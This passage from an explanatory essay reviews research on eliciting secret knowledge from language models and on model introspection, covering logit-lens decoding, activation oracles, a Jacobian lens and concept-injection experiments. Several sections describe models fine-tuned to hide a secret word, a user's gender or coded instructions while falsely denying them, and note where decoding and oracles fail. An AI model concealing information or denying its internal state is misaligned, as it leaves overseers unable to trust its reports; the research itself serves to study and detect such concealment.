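The 75% is less impressive than it looks because five guesses on each of ten prompts can produce up to 50 candidate words, and an observer who didn't know the secret would have to choose among them. When the team took the most frequent single guess across the ten prompts, the logit lens found the word for 25% of the models, compared with 80% for the model that guessed from hints. The 80% is high largely because the game requires the model to give away information about its word. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that guessing from hints would work on a model that was concealing an objective.

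A follow-up paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two other kinds of secret. One set of models gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender while denying that they knew the user's gender. Another model followed instructions written in Base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, but would not reveal them. Starting the model's reply for it, or getting it to write the user's next message, uncovered these two kinds of secret more than 90% of the time. Decoding the activations also helped, but less.

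Decoding a secret word from a model's activations can fail when the observer asks about the word directly, because the model can refuse without using it, and the activations may then contain no sign of it. The word is still in the weights, but to find it in the activations, the observer has to give the model a task that requires it.

As a control in the follow-up, the team applied the same decoding methods to the original model, before it had learned any secret. This gave almost no help in guessing the secret, so the decoded information came from the fine-tuning, not from the prompt or the decoder. The exception was the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

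The team also found that its early results had made decoding look too easy. In a previous draft, the fine-tuning data for the word and gender models was all related to the secret, which left signs of the secret in their activations even when it was not needed. For the final version, the team mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat. The 20 models in the first study were trained without such a mixture, so that study's decoding rates may also be too high.

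### Putting activations into words

The logit lens produces a list of tokens that somebody still has to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer ordinary questions about activations instead. The observer runs the target model on some text and records its activations. The oracle, a fine-tuned copy of the same model, then receives a question containing placeholder tokens, and a program adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own at those positions. If h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and v is the recorded one, the new value is

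h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|,

where |h| is the length of h. The rescaling gives every recorded activation the same strength as the one it joins.

The training set had about a million examples. Some asked about instructions the target model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words just before or after those whose activations were recorded. None used activations from a model with a secret. The oracle still found the secret word on 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier decoding method, and identified the coded instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The low rates for the secret word come from prompts that asked for it outright, which the models usually refused.

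An oracle might reconstruct the text that the target model was given and answer from that text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names this as a reason why oracles are hard to evaluate. To reduce the problem, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, gave each model only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Reconstructing the text would not help, because it contained only the name. With open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% for an oracle without the special training. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time.

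The open models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly. Questioning therefore worked far better than decoding here, although directly asking for the secret word had failed completely. The comparison slightly favours questioning, because a model that has read only a name may not yet have retrieved the person's favourite food. The form of the question also mattered, since the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

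Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and don't indicate when they are unsure. An oracle is a language model, so it can make up a plausible answer, as could the decoder that reconstructed stories from brain scans.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method that needs no second language model to interpret the activations. Their Jacobian lens estimates how much an activation in an intermediate layer tends to change what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

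J = average of ∂h′/∂h,

where h is the activation at that layer for one token, and h′ is the last layer's activation for the same token or a later one. The derivative shows how much each number in h′ changes after a tiny change to each number in h. The average covers many tokens in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a new activation by J, then converting the result into token scores in the model's usual way, gives a ranked list of words.

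The averaging separates the model's general tendency to say a word from an effect that depends on the context. Suppose one pattern of activation raises the score of "bread" by 3, but only in recipes, which make up 1% of the texts. Its average effect is 0.03. A pattern that raises the score by 1 in every text has an average effect of 1, so the lens associates it much more strongly with "bread".

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts" ranked highly in the lens. Once an observer has calculated J, applying the lens to a run is passive observation.

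According to global workspace theory, the brain makes a small share of its information available to many processes at once, including speech. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the patterns their lens detects have a similar function in language models. When they suppressed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning, which is evidence that it uses them. In another test, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and removing the newly learned patterns largely reversed the improvement.

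But most of what the model represents lies outside these patterns. The lens detects content that the model is disposed to put into words, so it can miss content that affects behaviour in other ways. In its basic form it finds only concepts that a single token can name, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

### Correct answers without looking inside

A model can describe itself correctly without examining its own state, just as people can know their blood group without looking at their blood. Early tests of introspection had trouble ruling this out. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical situations and a different model to predict the first one's responses. The first model predicted its own behaviour better, although the other had trained on examples of that behaviour. Binder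 and colleagues concluded that the first model had privileged access to information about itself.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) offered a simpler explanation. Models are good at predicting other models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most, so a model could predict itself better than other models can without any access to its internal states. In tests of models' knowledge of language, they found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what similarity would explain.

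Fine-tuning can also produce correct self-descriptions through simple association. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answer to each of 500 questions with a randomly chosen word. The model could then answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which it had not been trained on. It had apparently learned to associate each question with a word, and gave that word whether answering the question or predicting its answer.

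Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, call the general problem causal bypass. Suppose researchers train a model to report whether one of its activations is high, and in the training texts that activation is high whenever the topic is sport. The model could report perfectly by recognising the topic and ignoring the activation. Tang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning leads to such shortcuts. When they instead altered the activations and trained the model to report the altered values, it could no longer infer the answer from the surrounding text, and its reports became more accurate, especially on material unlike the training data.

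### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered activations in models that had no special training in introspection. Anthropic, where Lindsey works, first announced the results in October 2025. His definition of introspection requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes. The model also must not infer the state from its own earlier output, and must recognise the state before putting it into words. If someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word has become likely. The answer would be correct, but the model might not have recognised the state.

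Lindsey represented a concept such as "bread" by recording a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations at one layer makes the model more likely to talk about bread. He told each model that he could inject thoughts into its mind and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

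Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine Claude models that Lindsey tested, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and injection strength. None of the nine reported an injection in 100 trials without one, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Some versions of the models trained to refuse fewer requests gave many false alarms. Models trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants, succeeded no more often than their false alarms would explain.

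Lindsey tested whether the injection made the models more likely to say yes to anything by injecting the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. He found no increase in yes answers. He also tested whether the model claimed to notice an injection because doing so let it talk about the concept, by telling it that it could talk about any concept it liked if it noticed nothing. The model still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

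Most trials failed. In one, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the reply, but the model did not report detecting it. Results also depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

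### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Injecting a concept into a model tends to make the model mention it even without introspection, so naming the concept is weak evidence that the model introspects. It is harder to explain how the model notices that anything has changed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, studied these two abilities separately in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts.

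| Model | Noticed an injection, at the best layer | Named the right concept, at the best layer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These rates leave out garbled and irrelevant replies, which strong injections often caused. The best layer for noticing was not always the best for naming.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was Llama's most common wrong answer too, at 21.3%. The models' wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. If the models could partly identify the concept, we would expect many wrong answers to be close to it instead, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lindsey had seen a similar result after injecting random patterns that stood for no concept. At high strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injection in 9 of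 100 such trials, but the words it named had no obvious pattern.

Other experiments also suggest that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is, with the continuing injection sometimes pushing it towards the right word. Lederman and Mahowald put the injected word into the conversation beforehand, as if the model had just said it. At every layer, this helped the model name the word more than it helped it notice the injection. When they stopped the injection just before Qwen began to reply, it noticed the injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less after injections in later layers. Right guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones, after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses.

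Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that a test like this can easily mislead. They asked Qwen whether someone had injected a thought into a different model, which it had no information about. With injections at many layers, it answered yes as often as it did about itself. Even at a setting where it distinguished the two questions well, it answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the effect is real, because at such settings Qwen reported injections into itself more often than it gave any of these false answers. An experiment that used only unrelated questions as a control would have missed most of these errors.

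Models may detect more than they report. When Qwen and Llama denied noticing an injection, the logit lens often showed the probability of "yes" relative to "no" rising 10- to 1,000-fold in the middle layers, then falling in the last ones. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues find that detection is strongest when a model is acting as the assistant it learned to be in later training. Lindsey is on the team, so this doesn't independently confirm his results, but it fits the poor performance of models without that training.

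*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that is closer to a test of memory. The researchers injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights while it processed the earlier part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. Language models store some results of their calculations for earlier tokens and reuse them when processing later ones, so the injection could leave a trace in those stored results. The model normally reported 0.3% of injections. When it first read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

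The answers also carried some information about which of nine concepts the team had used. With the document, this rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of about 3.17 for perfect identification. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was not just reacting to noise in general. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the trace could make the right word more likely without the model recognising that anyone had injected it. On their view, the model stores information about the concept and its answers depend on it, but noticing the injection is a separate ability.

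### First-person access in a system that can be copied

Finding out what a person remembers requires asking them, which may change the memory. The operator of a language model can instead save the conversation so far, the calculations the model has kept and the settings for its random choices, then load them into a copy. The operator can ask the copy any question and then delete it, leaving the original unchanged. The copy gives the same answer the original would have given, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding. Moore's clerk could identify a machine's state in the same way, by using up a duplicate. So even if a model has a good method for finding out about its own state, an outsider with a copy can use it too.

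Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that a system introspects if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider without special knowledge could with the same amount of computation or less. Lindsey finds this definition more convincing than most. It is hard to apply literally to a system that an outsider can copy and question, and makes more sense as a comparison between methods. The models retrieved the favourite foods in the invented biographies far more reliably than an oracle reading their activations did.

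The models with secret words used them to write good hints, so, like the digital lock, they had first-person access to content they didn't report. Reporting requires a further mechanism, which may be missing, inaccurate or trained to produce false denials.

In one of Lindsey's experiments, a model seems to consult a record of its own past state. He asked Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but wrote the answer himself, choosing an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually answered that the word was an accident. If he retroactively injected "bread" into the activations from before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it, much as people do when they confabulate. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the answer, didn't have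 this effect. The model was therefore checking the answer against something it had stored earlier, but it couldn't detect the tampering.

None of these results depends on whether language models are conscious. Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from his experiments, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience. A conscious model would have the same difficulty with an edited record. It also could not tell from its state alone whether it was the original or a copy, because both would start with the same record of the past.
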